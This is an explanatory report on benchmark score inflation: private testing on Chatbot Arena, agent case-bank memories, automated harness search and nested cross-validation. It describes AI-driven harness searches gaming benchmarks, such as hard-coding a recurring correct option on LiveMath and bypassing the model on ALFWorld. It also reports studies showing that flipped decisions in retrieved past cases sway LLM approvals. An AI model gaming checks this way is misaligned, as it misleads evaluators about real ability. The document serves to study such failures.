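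### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by visitors' votes. Each visitor asks two anonymous models the same question and votes for the better answer. A model's Arena score depends on how often it wins and against which models. A model that leads another by 17 points wins about 52% of the votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the leaderboard's operator let a few companies test many models privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested ten. Many of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

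To measure the benefit, they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling the operator. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The error margins of about 20 points overlap, so these gaps are statistically unsurprising, but a company that could publish only the higher-scoring copy would gain four places without improving its model.

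Two copies of a model that give the same answers get the same score on a fixed test set, but in the Arena each copy is tested with different visitors and questions. Identical copies can therefore score differently, and picking the best one still inflates the score. An error margin of about 21 points corresponds to a standard error of about 11, so by the expected-maximum rule the highest score among 27 equally good models would be about 22 points too high on average.

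Singh and colleagues give larger but conflicting figures from simulations. A summary in their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten models, while the detailed account gives about 50 points from testing 20. The simulated models also differed in true quality, so part of either gain would come from choosing a genuinely better model.

LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, rejected the 100-point figure in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and said that the numbers in the original plot had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. It also disputed a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, giving 40.9% as the official figure. The second disagreement is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues' estimates for fully open models and for those released only as trained models add up to 38.6% of the data.

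In an earlier reply, the operator said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, and that this stops companies from reporting their highest test score. The programmer Simon Willison objected on his weblog that this doesn't address the main complaint, which is that a company can still test dozens of models and release the one that scored best. The published score would be inflated if it included votes from the private tests, because some of the luck that helped the model get chosen would remain in the score. If the operator counts only votes cast after the choice, that luck averages out.

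### Why both sets of results can be right

The two bodies of evidence are consistent after accounting for test set size. The insurance competition had 59,657 public questions and SWE-bench Verified has 500, so at the same accuracy, the standard error of a score is about 11 times as large on SWE-bench Verified.

The number of questions can also be misleading, as with the 4,000 brain recordings that came from only seven people. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, give another example from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their plain average over six tests with 28,659 questions in total. They examined two of these tests, with 1,319 and 14,042 questions, for a family of five closely related models. The smaller test supplied 8.6% of the two tests' questions but about 91% of the random variation in their average, because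 each test counts equally and scores on the smaller one are much noisier.

Inflation also depends on how close the top scores are. In Xu and colleagues' figures, Tau2 Retail and Tau2 Telecom each have 114 tasks and seven systems, but the correction is 2.2 points for Retail and 0.2 for Telecom. Telecom's leader is alone in its tier. Its score is also near 100%, which leaves less room for luck, but that explains only part of the difference. When scores are close, even a small inflation can change which system ranks first.

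The benchmarks also differ in how much feedback they give. Kaggle hides the answers and limits daily submissions, and some proposed leaderboards, such as Blum and Hardt's Ladder, give even less feedback. TDC gives developers the answers. On Chatbot Arena, only some companies could test many models, and this unequal feedback harms a ranking more than feedback that every team gets.

Someone who prunes a case base on a test set of only 200 queries often has a two-class problem, knows all the answers and has a program that can score thousands of versions in a night. Of the protections on the 2019 list, only similarity between versions remains, and hill climbing removes much of its effect. The drug-property leaderboards are therefore a better guide to the risk than ImageNet.

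### The tries that nobody recorded

All of these studies except the deliberate experiments use published results. A leaderboard lists the systems people submitted but not the versions they tried and dropped, so an outsider can't subtract the inflation those versions caused.

Yang and Chen calculate the largest number of versions a company could have tested privately for its model's lead over a rival to still be good evidence that at least one of the company's models is better. This number depends on how similar the versions were, so the result is a curve. For example, 27 private versions require as large a lead as 5 to 19 unrelated versions would, depending on how similar the 27 are.

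Yang and Chen tested 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be evidence that it was better, even if its makers had tried only one version. Adjacent models on a list of 395 are bound to be close, so this doesn't mean that the first-placed model is no better than the fiftieth. Of the three leads that passed the test, the third-placed model's would fail if its makers had tried three or more versions. Whether the first-placed model's lead passes depends on how similar its hidden versions were, which nobody outside the company can check.

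Missing records limit the other studies too. Koleiev and colleagues found that two models had been accidentally tuned on test data, but they could not run four of the ten models, so they can't say how common the fault is. A small gap between public and private scores on Kaggle is evidence about people competing under its rules, not about what they would do if they had the test answers.

A maker who prunes a case base can save every version's answers to every query, a record that outsiders lack. Xu and colleagues' resampling method assumes a fixed list of competitors, but a hill-climbing search run on a different sample of queries would have tried different prunings. To correct the final score with this method, the maker would have to run the whole search again on each sample.

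## What happens when language-model agents and their memories are tuned on the benchmark?

A language-model agent works through a task in steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its maker can tune it without changing the model by changing the prompts, tools, control code and memory of past cases, which together make up the agent's *harness*. Agent benchmarks often have only 50 to 500 tasks, and other AI agents now do much of the tuning by writing and testing dozens of harnesses in a few hours. The gains they find usually shrink on tasks not used for tuning, and sometimes vanish. Some of the gains that carry over come from extra computing on each task or from a quirk found throughout the benchmark.

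### Memories that grow during a test

An agent's memory of past tasks is a case base, which researchers often call a *case bank*. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the agent fills by itself. Each case records a situation, what the agent did and a numerical reward for how well it worked. The agent follows the usual case-based cycle, and the program stores each result as a new case. The language model stays fixed, but the retrieval rule changes as the program learns from past rewards which cases tend to help in which situations.

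ReasoningBank, a similar system, stores short lessons drawn from past attempts. It relies on a language model's own judgment of whether each attempt succeeded.

An ordinary evaluation fixes the case base before the test starts. A test in which the agent's memory grows can still be fair if it scores each task once, before the outcome enters the memory, and gives only the kind of feedback the agent would receive in use. For example, a clinic's assistant would learn from Monday's patients before it saw Tuesday's, so scoring it in this order reflects how it would be used. But if nobody will tell the assistant whether its diagnoses were right, storing the benchmark's official verdicts in its memory gives it an advantage it won't have in the clinic. Having the agent judge its own outcomes avoids this problem, but some of the labels will be wrong.

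An agent that repeats the same tasks can raise its score without learning anything that would help with a new question. Suppose it gets 60 of 100 four-option questions right, stores each answer and whether it was right, and takes the test again. It repeats its 60 correct answers and guesses among the three untried options on the other 40, which gives about 13 more. Its score rises to about 73% on the second pass, 87% on the third and 100% on the fourth.

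Zhou and colleagues report scores of 87.88% on the validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 79.40% on its test questions. The validation figure is a "Pass@3" score, which normally counts a question as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. If the verdict on one attempt enters the case bank before the next, the later attempts benefit from it. The test figure is safer because GAIA's organisers keep the test answers private, so the agent never receives verdicts to store. Zhou and colleagues also found that case memory added 4.7 to 9.6 points on out-of-distribution tasks, which differ in kind from those the agent had learned on.

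### What three past cases can do to a decision

Small edits to a case bank can greatly change a model's answers. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote refund, warranty and claim requests under nine paraphrased public policies and kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. They showed the model each request beside three near-copies, each with a recorded decision, and changed only the recorded decisions. Switching all three from DENY to APPROVE raised the model's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points (95% interval 28.7 to 49.0).

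One request comes from a guest who wants a refund because the hot water in a holiday rental runs out after ten minutes of showering. DeepSeek approved the request in three of six tries when shown no past cases. It never approved it when shown three past cases marked DENY, and always approved it when the same three cases were marked APPROVE.

These requests were deliberately close calls, so the 39-point effect doesn't apply to clear-cut ones. But a search over case bases finds most of its gains on close calls, since a small edit can flip the decision. The effect also depended on how closely the cases resembled the request. Near-copies of a different request under the same policy moved approval by only 6.3 points, which could be chance.

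Yao and colleagues also let a keyword search pick the three cases from a store of 780. Flipping every stored decision moved DeepSeek 24.9 points towards the flipped decisions, or 15.6 points when the store held no near-copies of the request. Warnings in the prompt only partly reduced the original effect of 39.0 points. Telling the model not to rely on recorded decisions cut it to 29.1 points, and telling it that past decisions might be wrong cut it to 21.8.

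Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions, by 11 to 28 points. Yao and colleagues detected no such effect in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol, and with one set of cases Sol moved slightly away from the recorded decisions. A case bank tuned for one model may therefore be a poor fit for its successor.

The facts of the cases had the opposite effect. With the decisions hidden, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests beside cases that deserved approval than beside cases that deserved denial, by 13 to 41 points. Next to a rental with no hot water at all, one with ten minutes of hot water presumably seems like a minor inconvenience. An approved neighbour can only pull a query towards approval in a nearest-neighbour system, but deleting an approved case could move a language model's decision either way, which probably gives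 a hill climber more ways to fit individual test queries.

### A memory tested on separate questions

In *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) tested an agent's memories on held-out questions, as a case bank needs. The memories are *counterfactuals*, notes on whether changing some piece of evidence in an earlier case would change its answer. They drew memories from 517 business exam questions, tuned on 177 others and tested on another 710. They froze the model, the prompt and the rule for accepting a memory's advice before the test run.

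With an empty memory, the model got 56.5% of the test questions right. With four different case banks of 179 to 517 memories, it got 57.5% to 57.7%. The bank that did best on the tuning questions had 189 memories. On the test, using it corrected 17 wrong answers and made nine right answers wrong, a net gain of eight questions out of 710. If the memories made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in six, and the 95% intervals for the gain in accuracy include zero for all four banks.

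The contents of the memories may explain why they had so little effect. Han and colleagues found that about 85% of them contained numbers specific to the original question, and about 91% described a change that had left the answer the same. Adding more memories of this kind barely helped.

They also worked out when such a test can prove that a memory update improved accuracy. The memory has to be read-only during the evaluation. The scores also can't influence what the memory contains, how the program searches it or whether anyone undoes an update, because in that case the questions have become tuning data. If these conditions hold, Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee for a single update tested on *n* questions. With 95% confidence, the true gain is at least

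observed gain − √(2 ln(20)/*n*)

For 710 questions the subtracted margin is 9.2 points, so a gain of 1.1 points is far too small. The margin is pessimistic because it ignores that most answers stay the same when the memory changes. Still, a developer needs thousands of test questions, or some luck, to show a gain of two or three points from a better memory.

### How a program searches for a better harness

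Memory is one part of the harness, and automated search can rewrite all of it. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, published one of the best-known methods in March 2026. Each harness is a single Python program that decides what the language model sees and when. A second AI agent, the *proposer*, writes new versions of that program. The proposer was Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and the search goes like this:

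1. The program scores a few existing harnesses on a set of *search tasks*. It saves their code, their scores and full logs of what the model did on every task.
2. The proposer browses these files, looks for reasons why earlier harnesses failed, and writes two or three new ones.
3. The program checks that each new harness runs, scores it on the search tasks and saves its files next to the others.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, typically for 20 rounds and about 60 harnesses.
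5. The researchers take the best harnesses, judged by accuracy and sometimes also by the amount of text the model has to read, and score them on test tasks.

This resembles hill climbing over cases, but each try gives the proposer far more information than a single score. One evaluation can produce up to ten million *tokens* (word fragments) of logs, and in the most demanding setting the proposer read a median of 82 files per round. On a set of text-classification questions, the best harness it found using only code and scores got 41.3% of the search questions right, compared with 56.7% when it also had the full logs.

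So much detail about the search tasks also makes it easy to fit them. In the same experiment, the harness that Lee and colleagues selected got 48.6% on the test questions, about eight points below the best search score. The test questions may have been harder, and the two scores may come from different harnesses. The selected harness still beat the best earlier hand-designed harness, which got 40.9% on the same test.

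### Unseen problems and the same 89 tasks

Lee and colleagues used Meta-Harness on two further problems, and their evidence for the two differs greatly. In the first, which is close to case-based reasoning, the harness could look up worked examples in a collection of at least 500,000 solved mathematics problems before it answered an olympiad question. The proposer wrote 109 retrieval programs over 40 rounds, using 250 search problems, and Lee and colleagues picked one by its search score. They then tested it on 200 problems not used in the search, with five language models, four of them new to the harness. They had also removed copies of the test and search problems from the collection and checked the top search results for leaks.

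The chosen program averaged 4.7 points more than the same models without retrieval. It beat ordinary keyword search by 1.3 points, or between two and three problems out of 200, and beat a method that retrieves the five problems with the most similar meaning by only 0.7 points. So retrieval helped, but the automated search added little beyond a standard tool.

The second problem was Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 difficult command-line tasks. Lee and colleagues searched for a harness using all 89 tasks and reported its score on the same 89. With Claude Opus 4.6, their harness solved 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for a hand-built harness that was one of the search's starting points. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it solved 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for the next-best published result. Each lead amounts to about two tasks.

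They defend the choice by treating Terminal-Bench 2 as a discovery problem, in which the aim is to find a harness that does well on a hard and publicly contested benchmark, and they point out that other teams also refine their harnesses on it repeatedly. The benchmark is small and expensive to run, so holding some tasks back would have weakened the signal that guides the search. They also read through the evolved harnesses and searched them automatically for text copied from particular tasks. They add that overfitting is easier to spot in code than inside a neural network, because anyone can read a list of hard-coded answers.

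The audits help against leaks, but they can't detect test-tuning. A general instruction such as "check the output file before finishing" can be selected because it happened to help on two of these 89 tasks. If 60 equally good harnesses each ran once, and any two of them differed on a tenth of the tasks, picking the top scorer would inflate its score by about 5.5 points, which is more than either lead. Rerunning that harness would remove the luck of individual runs, but not the luck of having these particular tasks.

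### Extra attempts as a rival explanation

If the aim is to solve those 89 tasks, the harness search should be compared with simpler ways of using the same amount of computing on them. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) made that comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark. It used a search program called Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), which works much like Meta-Harness, and gave every method five attempts per task. The table shows averages over three models. In the last column, the methods could use the benchmark's own checks to see whether an attempt had worked.

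| Method | Final answer correct, no checks available | Solved at least once in five attempts, checks available |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate attempts, best one chosen | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness search across all tasks (AHE) | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness rewritten separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

A single attempt with the starting harness solved about 68% of tasks. Without the checks, the search across all tasks solved slightly fewer. With them, it solved more than a single attempt but fewer than either kind of plain retrying. The last column is a poor measure of how an agent would do alone, because it counts a task as solved if any of five tries succeeds. But it shows that a search that runs every task five times can produce a much higher score without designing anything better.

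To test for transfer, Wang and colleagues then gave AHE 45 tasks to search on, used ten others to pick the best harness, and scored that harness on the remaining 34. The three models averaged 63.2% with either the starting harness or the evolved one. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

This is a serious result for anyone who reads the same-task scores as progress, but the experiment was small. A single score on 34 tasks has a standard error of about eight points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of a few points. Ten tasks are also very few for choosing a winner, and the search had a much smaller budget than a typical Meta-Harness run.

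In the same study, rewriting the harness clearly helped on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it kept retrying with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could also write itself tools, notes and instructions during the game, under the same limit on actions. This is legitimate learning during a test, like the clinic's assistant learning from Monday's patients, because each harness served one game and the feedback came from playing that game, as it would for any player. It doesn't show that a harness written for one game would help with another.

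### Where the gains come from

In October 2026 Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, introduced a way to divide a harness's gain into parts. They start with the rise in score on the search tasks and build two extra systems for comparison. One is the original harness with as much computing as the evolved one uses, for example by running it ten times and taking a majority vote. The other is the evolved harness with its benchmark-specific shortcuts disabled. An AI agent finds the shortcuts and a person reviews its decisions. The parts are then:

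- overfitting = evolved harness − evolved harness without shortcuts
- test-time compute = original harness with extra computing − original harness
- remainder = total gain − overfitting − test-time compute

They applied this to 25 combinations of search program, language model and benchmark, and 21 showed a statistically significant gain. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and test-time compute for 14%. The overfitting figure is a minimum because the agent may miss shortcuts, so general improvement accounts for at most the remainder.

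Averages over all 21 hide large differences between the benchmarks. The table gives the average shares for each, worked out from the published results.

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Test-time compute | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulator) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (many varied answers to one question) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
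| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The 54% therefore depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, since 13 of the 21 gains come from the two with the most obvious shortcuts. On CREATE, which rewards a large pool of good answers, one evolved harness called the model 20 times per question. SWE-bench Verified looks much better, but two harnesses whose gains there fell entirely in the remainder did worse than the starting harness on separate test tasks.

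Ding and colleagues also tested whether a separate tuning set would solve the problem. From each of 16 Meta-Harness searches, they took the harness that scored best on the search tasks and the one that scored best on the tuning set, then ran both on test tasks. The tuning-set winner did better than the search-task winner in ten searches and worse in six. It scored about eight points higher on average on ALFWorld and SWE-bench Verified, and about the same on the other two benchmarks. The tuning sets had only 18 to 80 tasks, so selection based on them was bound to be noisy. In 14 of the 16 searches, the tuning-set winner's gain on the test tasks was still smaller than the gain reported during the search.

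### Why a random split can't expose a shared flaw

Many LiveMath questions include an option with the claim that another option is true but that mathematicians can prove something stronger. This option appeared in 21 of the 35 search questions and was correct every time. All three search programs that Ding and colleagues tested found this shortcut. One wrote code that searched for the option's wording and chose that option without calling the language model, and the other two added instructions that favoured it.

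A held-out test set didn't reveal this, because the option also appeared in 53 of the 124 test questions and was correct in all 53. The evolved harness for the smallest model answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71 (31%), for an overall test score of 60%.

The arithmetic shows why splitting the data doesn't help. Let *s* be the share of benchmark questions that contain the shortcut, and *a* the system's accuracy on the rest. If the shortcut always works, the expected score is

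*s* + (1 − *s*) × *a*

A random split gives every part about the same *s*, so *s* raises the search, tuning and test scores by about the same amount. In LiveMath's test set *s* is 43% and *a* is 31%, which gives a score of 60%. That is a fair estimate of accuracy on LiveMath questions, but 31% is the better estimate for mathematics questions written by someone who doesn't use that option. A test set ten times larger would give the same 60% with a smaller margin of error.

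Comparing tuning and test scores shows what a system has learned about the particular questions in the tuning set. It can't detect reliance on a pattern that both sets share, and a random split is meant to make the sets alike. This problem isn't limited to language models. Suppose a clinic copied its pneumonia records from a ward that writes temperatures in Fahrenheit, and all its other records from wards that use Celsius. A nearest-neighbour program would recognise pneumonia by temperatures near 100. It would score very well on the case pool, the tuning set and the test set, however carefully the staff divided the patients, but it would miss pneumonia patients from wards that use Celsius.

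The ALFWorld result shows that even a deliberate split can fail. Ding and colleagues kept several task types, and some tasks in one room, out of the search set. For a very small model (0.8 billion parameters), the search still produced a 503-line program that never called the language model. The program used a table of where objects usually are and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them. It solved every search task and 93.3% of the test tasks. The simulator's rules were the same in every part of the split. Ding and colleagues also suspect that the proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, already knew this popular benchmark from its training.

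Whether that counts as overfitting depends on what the score is for. Someone who only needs to solve tasks in this simulator has a fast, inexpensive program that works. But the result is of little use for judging how well a small language model can plan, because the model did none of the planning.

To find such flaws, a developer can instead read the harness, score questions that have the suspicious feature separately from those that don't, as Ding and colleagues did for LiveMath, or disable the shortcut and run the test again. New questions from a different source are better, because they can expose a flaw that nobody thought to look for.

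### Results on hidden and newer tasks

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI models improve harnesses, while keeping the test tasks out of the models' reach. The model sees full logs for one set of tasks but only an average score for a second, the tuning set. After the model submits its final harness, a server scores that harness on the test tasks. Five models worked on four benchmarks in 180 runs. In 115 of the 162 runs with a tuning score, the final test score was lower than the best tuning score during the run.

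If tuning scores were as likely to be too low as too high, they would have been too high in about 81 runs. Selection would explain why more runs ended that way. Ursekar and colleagues point out that the tuning tasks may also have been easier than the test tasks, and that their data can't separate the two explanations. The runs also aren't independent evidence, because each benchmark has one fixed split, so an easy tuning set would produce the same pattern in all of that benchmark's runs.

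Most of the harnesses improved, but how much depended on how bad they were at the start. On GAIA, tuning closed 31% of the gap to a perfect score when the starting harness didn't work at all, and 2% when it was already good. Extra test-time compute contributed here too. In one run, Claude Opus 5 improved a question-answering harness partly by making it research each question several times in parallel, at one point six times.

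*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) went further and separated the tasks by date. It came from a different group from the one that tested AHE. It used SWE-rebench, a collection of software repair tasks updated monthly. The search used 110 tasks and the tuning set had 50, all released by February 2026. The first test set was the March 2026 release, with 108 Python tasks. The second was the July 2026 release, with 107 tasks in five programming languages, only 20 of them in Python.

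VERSE lets the proposer try a draft harness on a few search tasks before submitting it, and rewrite its own tools and notes between rounds. Four published search programs, including Meta-Harness and AHE, were rebuilt and each run with and without VERSE. The starting harness solved 34.0% of the March tasks and 27.4% of the July tasks.

| Search program | March tasks | March tasks, with VERSE | July tasks | July tasks, with VERSE |
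|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 39.2% | 42.3% | 28.7% | 37.7% |
| AHE | 34.0% | 35.2% | 26.2% | 30.2% |
| Self-Harness | 29.6% | 34.9% | 29.3% | 30.2% |
| HarnessX | 32.7% | 35.8% | 27.4% | 37.7% |

Without VERSE, only Meta-Harness beat the starting harness on the March tasks, by 5.2 points, and its lead fell to 1.2 points on the July tasks. A test on Python tasks alone would have made Meta-Harness look much more useful than it was for other languages. With VERSE, all four programs beat the starting harness on both sets, by 2.8 to 10.3 points on the July tasks. The VERSE results are the best evidence in these papers that automated harness search can find improvements that last.

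The evidence comes from one search per entry, however. The researchers scored each finished harness three times, which measures the noise in testing but not how much results would vary between searches. HarnessX shows how noisy the scores are. Nothing its search produced beat the starting harness on the tuning set, so its 32.7% and the 34.0% above are two measurements of the same harness. The headline comparison of 42.3% with 39.2% also compares the best of four VERSE results with the best of four ordinary ones, both chosen by test score, so both figures are probably a little high. It's more convincing that VERSE helped all four programs on both test sets.

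Little of the tuning in these searches was steady progress. The logs show that, over 18 searches, the submitted edits fixed 148 tuning tasks and broke 134, counting only changes that happened again on a second run. About half of all the changes in tuning results didn't happen again.

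## Which cross-validation design measures the true gain from pruning?

When cases are too scarce for a separate test set, nested cross-validation gives the most trustworthy estimate. It repeats the whole pruning search inside each split of the data, so it never tests a case base on queries used to choose it. Two common shortcuts, pruning before cross-validation and reporting the best score from the search, count luck as part of the gain. In the constructed example below, reporting the best score gives a gain of 13 points, compared with 0.8 from nested cross-validation.

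Ordinary cross-validation divides the cases into equal parts called *folds*. The maker uses each fold in turn as the queries and the other folds as the case pool, then averages the scores. Every case therefore serves as a query once, which helps a lot when the maker has only a few hundred cases.

### Four designs for 500 cases

Suppose a clinic has 500 solved cases, and its nearest-neighbour system gets about 70% right when it uses all of them. A hill climber deletes cases until the system's leave-one-out score stops rising, at 83%. The staff want to know how much better the pruned system will do on new patients. The cross-validation designs they might use differ in which queries guide the deletions and which are used to compute the published score.

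| Design | Queries that guide the pruning | Queries behind the published score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prune on all the data, then cross-validate | All 500 | The same 500, or those that survived | Every test query helped to choose the cases |
| Report the best leave-one-out score | All 500 | The same 500 | The score is the highest of thousands |
| One three-way split | 100 tuning queries | 100 others | Few test queries and a smaller pool |
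| Nested cross-validation | 400 in each of five rounds | The other 100 in each round | Much more computing |

### Pruning first and cross-validating afterwards

In the first design, the climber prunes the 500 cases to, say, 150. The staff then divide these 150 into five folds and use each fold as queries against the other four. No query is matched against its own stored answer, but, as with DROP1, deleting a case also deletes a query, so the test loses many of its hardest queries.

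A better version keeps all 500 cases as queries and answers each fold from the surviving cases in the other four. However, each query has already influenced which cases survived. This fault is called *selection outside the folds*, and researchers who classify tumours by gene activity learned about it by making the same mistake. They had a few dozen tissue samples and thousands of genes, so they first picked a few useful genes using all the samples, then cross-validated a classifier that used only those genes.

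Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured how much selection bias lowers the estimated error. On 62 colon samples with 2,000 genes, a search that added one gene at a time reached a leave-one-out error of 6.5% with three genes. When they repeated the gene selection inside each of ten folds, the error was about 15%. On 72 leukaemia samples, the same change raised the error from zero to about 5%.

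They also shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times, so that the genes carried no information about the labels. When they selected genes outside the folds, the average error was still close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. When they selected genes inside the folds, the error was between 40% and 45%, roughly what guessing would give. In a separate check, they selected genes on one half of the real samples and tested on the other. The error from ten-fold cross-validation with selection inside the folds was close to the error on the held-out half.

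Ambroise and McLachlan were selecting genes, not cases, but they also did something very like pruning. When they deleted the colon samples with doubtful labels, the bias almost vanished. They say this is to be expected, because a classifier's error will be close to zero if someone removes all the samples that are hard to classify.

The bias is smaller when there is less to choose. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot tuned only two settings of a classifier on 13 datasets. Tuning once on all the data, instead of separately inside each fold, made the error look 0.02 to 1.19 points lower than it should have, and the difference was statistically significant on 11 of the datasets. A hill climber that makes 500 decisions to keep or delete a case has far more room to fit its queries than a procedure that tunes two settings.

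### Reporting the best leave-one-out score

Leave-one-out works well for scoring a case base that nobody has tuned, because the estimate is almost unbiased and each query can draw on nearly all the cases. The clinic's 70% for the full pool is therefore a fair figure, provided that the staff did not use the same score to choose *k* or the feature weights.

The 83% is the best score found in a search and is therefore inflated, like the scores that guided Gabel and Godehardt's climbers. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested the effect of reporting the best score on simulated data with no real difference between the classes. Each dataset had 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 random features, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. They tuned one classifier by ten-fold cross-validation and another by leave-one-out,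 and recorded the lowest error found for each. The lowest error averaged 37.8% for the first and 41.7% for the second. In more than a fifth of the datasets, the estimated error was over 20 points too low.

More adjustable parts make the problem worse. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of the same classifier, one with a single scale shared by all features and one with a separate scale for each. The flexible version had the better leave-one-out score on 11 of the 13 datasets but the higher test error on 10. On a heart disease dataset, its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version. The flexible version could have matched the simple one by giving every feature the same scale, so the extra freedom caused the harm. Pruning a case base adds the same kind of freedom, since the search can keep the full pool or drop cases from it.

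### One split into three parts

The third design is the usual split into a case pool of 300 cases, a tuning set of 100 and a test set of 100. The full and pruned systems each answer the same 100 test queries once.

This gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the gain. Suppose exactly one of the two systems, pruned or full, is right on about 9% of queries. The formula for similar versions then gives the difference between their scores a standard error of √(0.09/100), or 3 points, so the test could not reliably detect a real gain of two points. The pool has also shrunk from 500 cases to 300, which may favour either pruning or the full pool, depending on how crowded the cases are.

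With 10,000 cases, these objections mostly disappear, and a three-way split is simpler and much cheaper than nesting. With 500, it wastes too much.

### Nested cross-validation step by step

Nested cross-validation gives every case a turn in the test set. The outer folds measure accuracy, and all the tuning happens inside the cases that remain. For the clinic, the procedure goes like this:

1. Divide the 500 cases into five outer folds of 100, each with about the same mix of diagnoses.
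2. Set one fold aside as the outer queries. The other 400 cases are the pool for this round.
3. Tune the unpruned system on the 400 cases. Try a fixed list of settings, say 20 combinations of *k* and feature weights, and keep the one with the best score within the 400.
4. Tune the pruned system on the same 400 cases. Run the hill climber under each of the same 20 settings and keep the best result by the same kind of score.
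5. Freeze both systems, put the 100 outer queries to each, and save every answer.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with each of the other folds as the outer queries. Start again from all 400 cases each time, and carry over no deletions or settings from earlier rounds.
7. In each fold, subtract the unpruned score from the pruned score, then average the five differences.

Step 3 is easy to forget. If the staff tune *k* and the weights for the pruned system but leave the full pool on its default settings, the difference in scores will include the benefit of tuning, which will be mistaken for a gain from pruning.

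The tuning inside a round can still overfit. In step 4, for example, the winning search may be one that fitted the 400 cases too closely. That makes the pruned system worse, but it doesn't bias the estimate, because the score on the outer queries will include the loss. The staff could reduce the overfitting by holding back some of the 400 cases to choose between finished searches.

Varma and Simon tried nested cross-validation on their random data. The average error estimate was 54.2%, compared with a true error of 50%, so most of the bias was gone and the remainder made the classifier look slightly worse than it was. They attributed the remainder to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that can't fully explain it, since training on more random samples wouldn't reduce the error. A likelier cause is that their outer loop left out one sample at a time. Removing one of 20 samples from a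 class leaves 19 against 20, which tilts the classifier towards the other class, the wrong answer for the left-out sample.

In an extreme case, this tilt reduces the leave-one-out score to 0%. Suppose the clinic has 250 flu cases and 250 pneumonia cases, and its system always returns the most common diagnosis in its case base. When a flu case is the query, leaving it out puts pneumonia ahead by 250 to 249, so the answer is wrong. The same happens in reverse for pneumonia. Every answer is wrong, although the system would get half of all new patients right. Folds with equal shares of each class, as in step 1, avoid this.

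The design is much older than its name. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Mervyn Stone called it "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice" in 1974.

### Reading a gain of 0.8 points

Suppose the clinic's five rounds give the following results, and the climber again ends each search at about 83% on the cases that guided it.

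| Outer fold | Unpruned | Pruned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 71% | +1 |
| 2 | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| 3 | 68% | 70% | +2 |
| 4 | 71% | 70% | −1 |
| 5 | 69% | 71% | +2 |
| Average | 70.0% | 70.8% | +0.8 |

Pruning appeared to raise the search score by 13 points, from 70% to 83%. On queries not used for pruning, the gain was 0.8 points, or four more correct answers out of 500, so the other 12.2 points were inflation.

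The staff can use the spread of the five differences to judge whether the average difference of 0.8 points could be luck. The differences have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and dividing by √5 gives a standard error of about 0.6. Both systems answered the same queries, so a hard fold like the third lowers both scores, and its effect mostly cancels out in the difference. If the staff treated the two columns as separate experiments, the standard error would be 0.8.

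But 0.6 is too small, because it is calculated as if the folds were five independent experiments. Any two of the five pools share 300 of their 400 cases, and each case is a query once and in the pool four times. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) reports a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features in which intervals from the usual calculation missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no unbiased estimator of the variance of k-fold cross-validation works for all kinds of data.

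Nadeau and Bengio give a simple correction that adds the ratio of test cases to pool cases to the usual 1/5, so the variance of the differences is multiplied by 1/5 + 100/400 = 0.45 instead of 0.2. The standard error rises from 0.6 to about 0.9, which is larger than the gain. They derived the correction for repeated random splits, so it is only approximate for five fixed folds.

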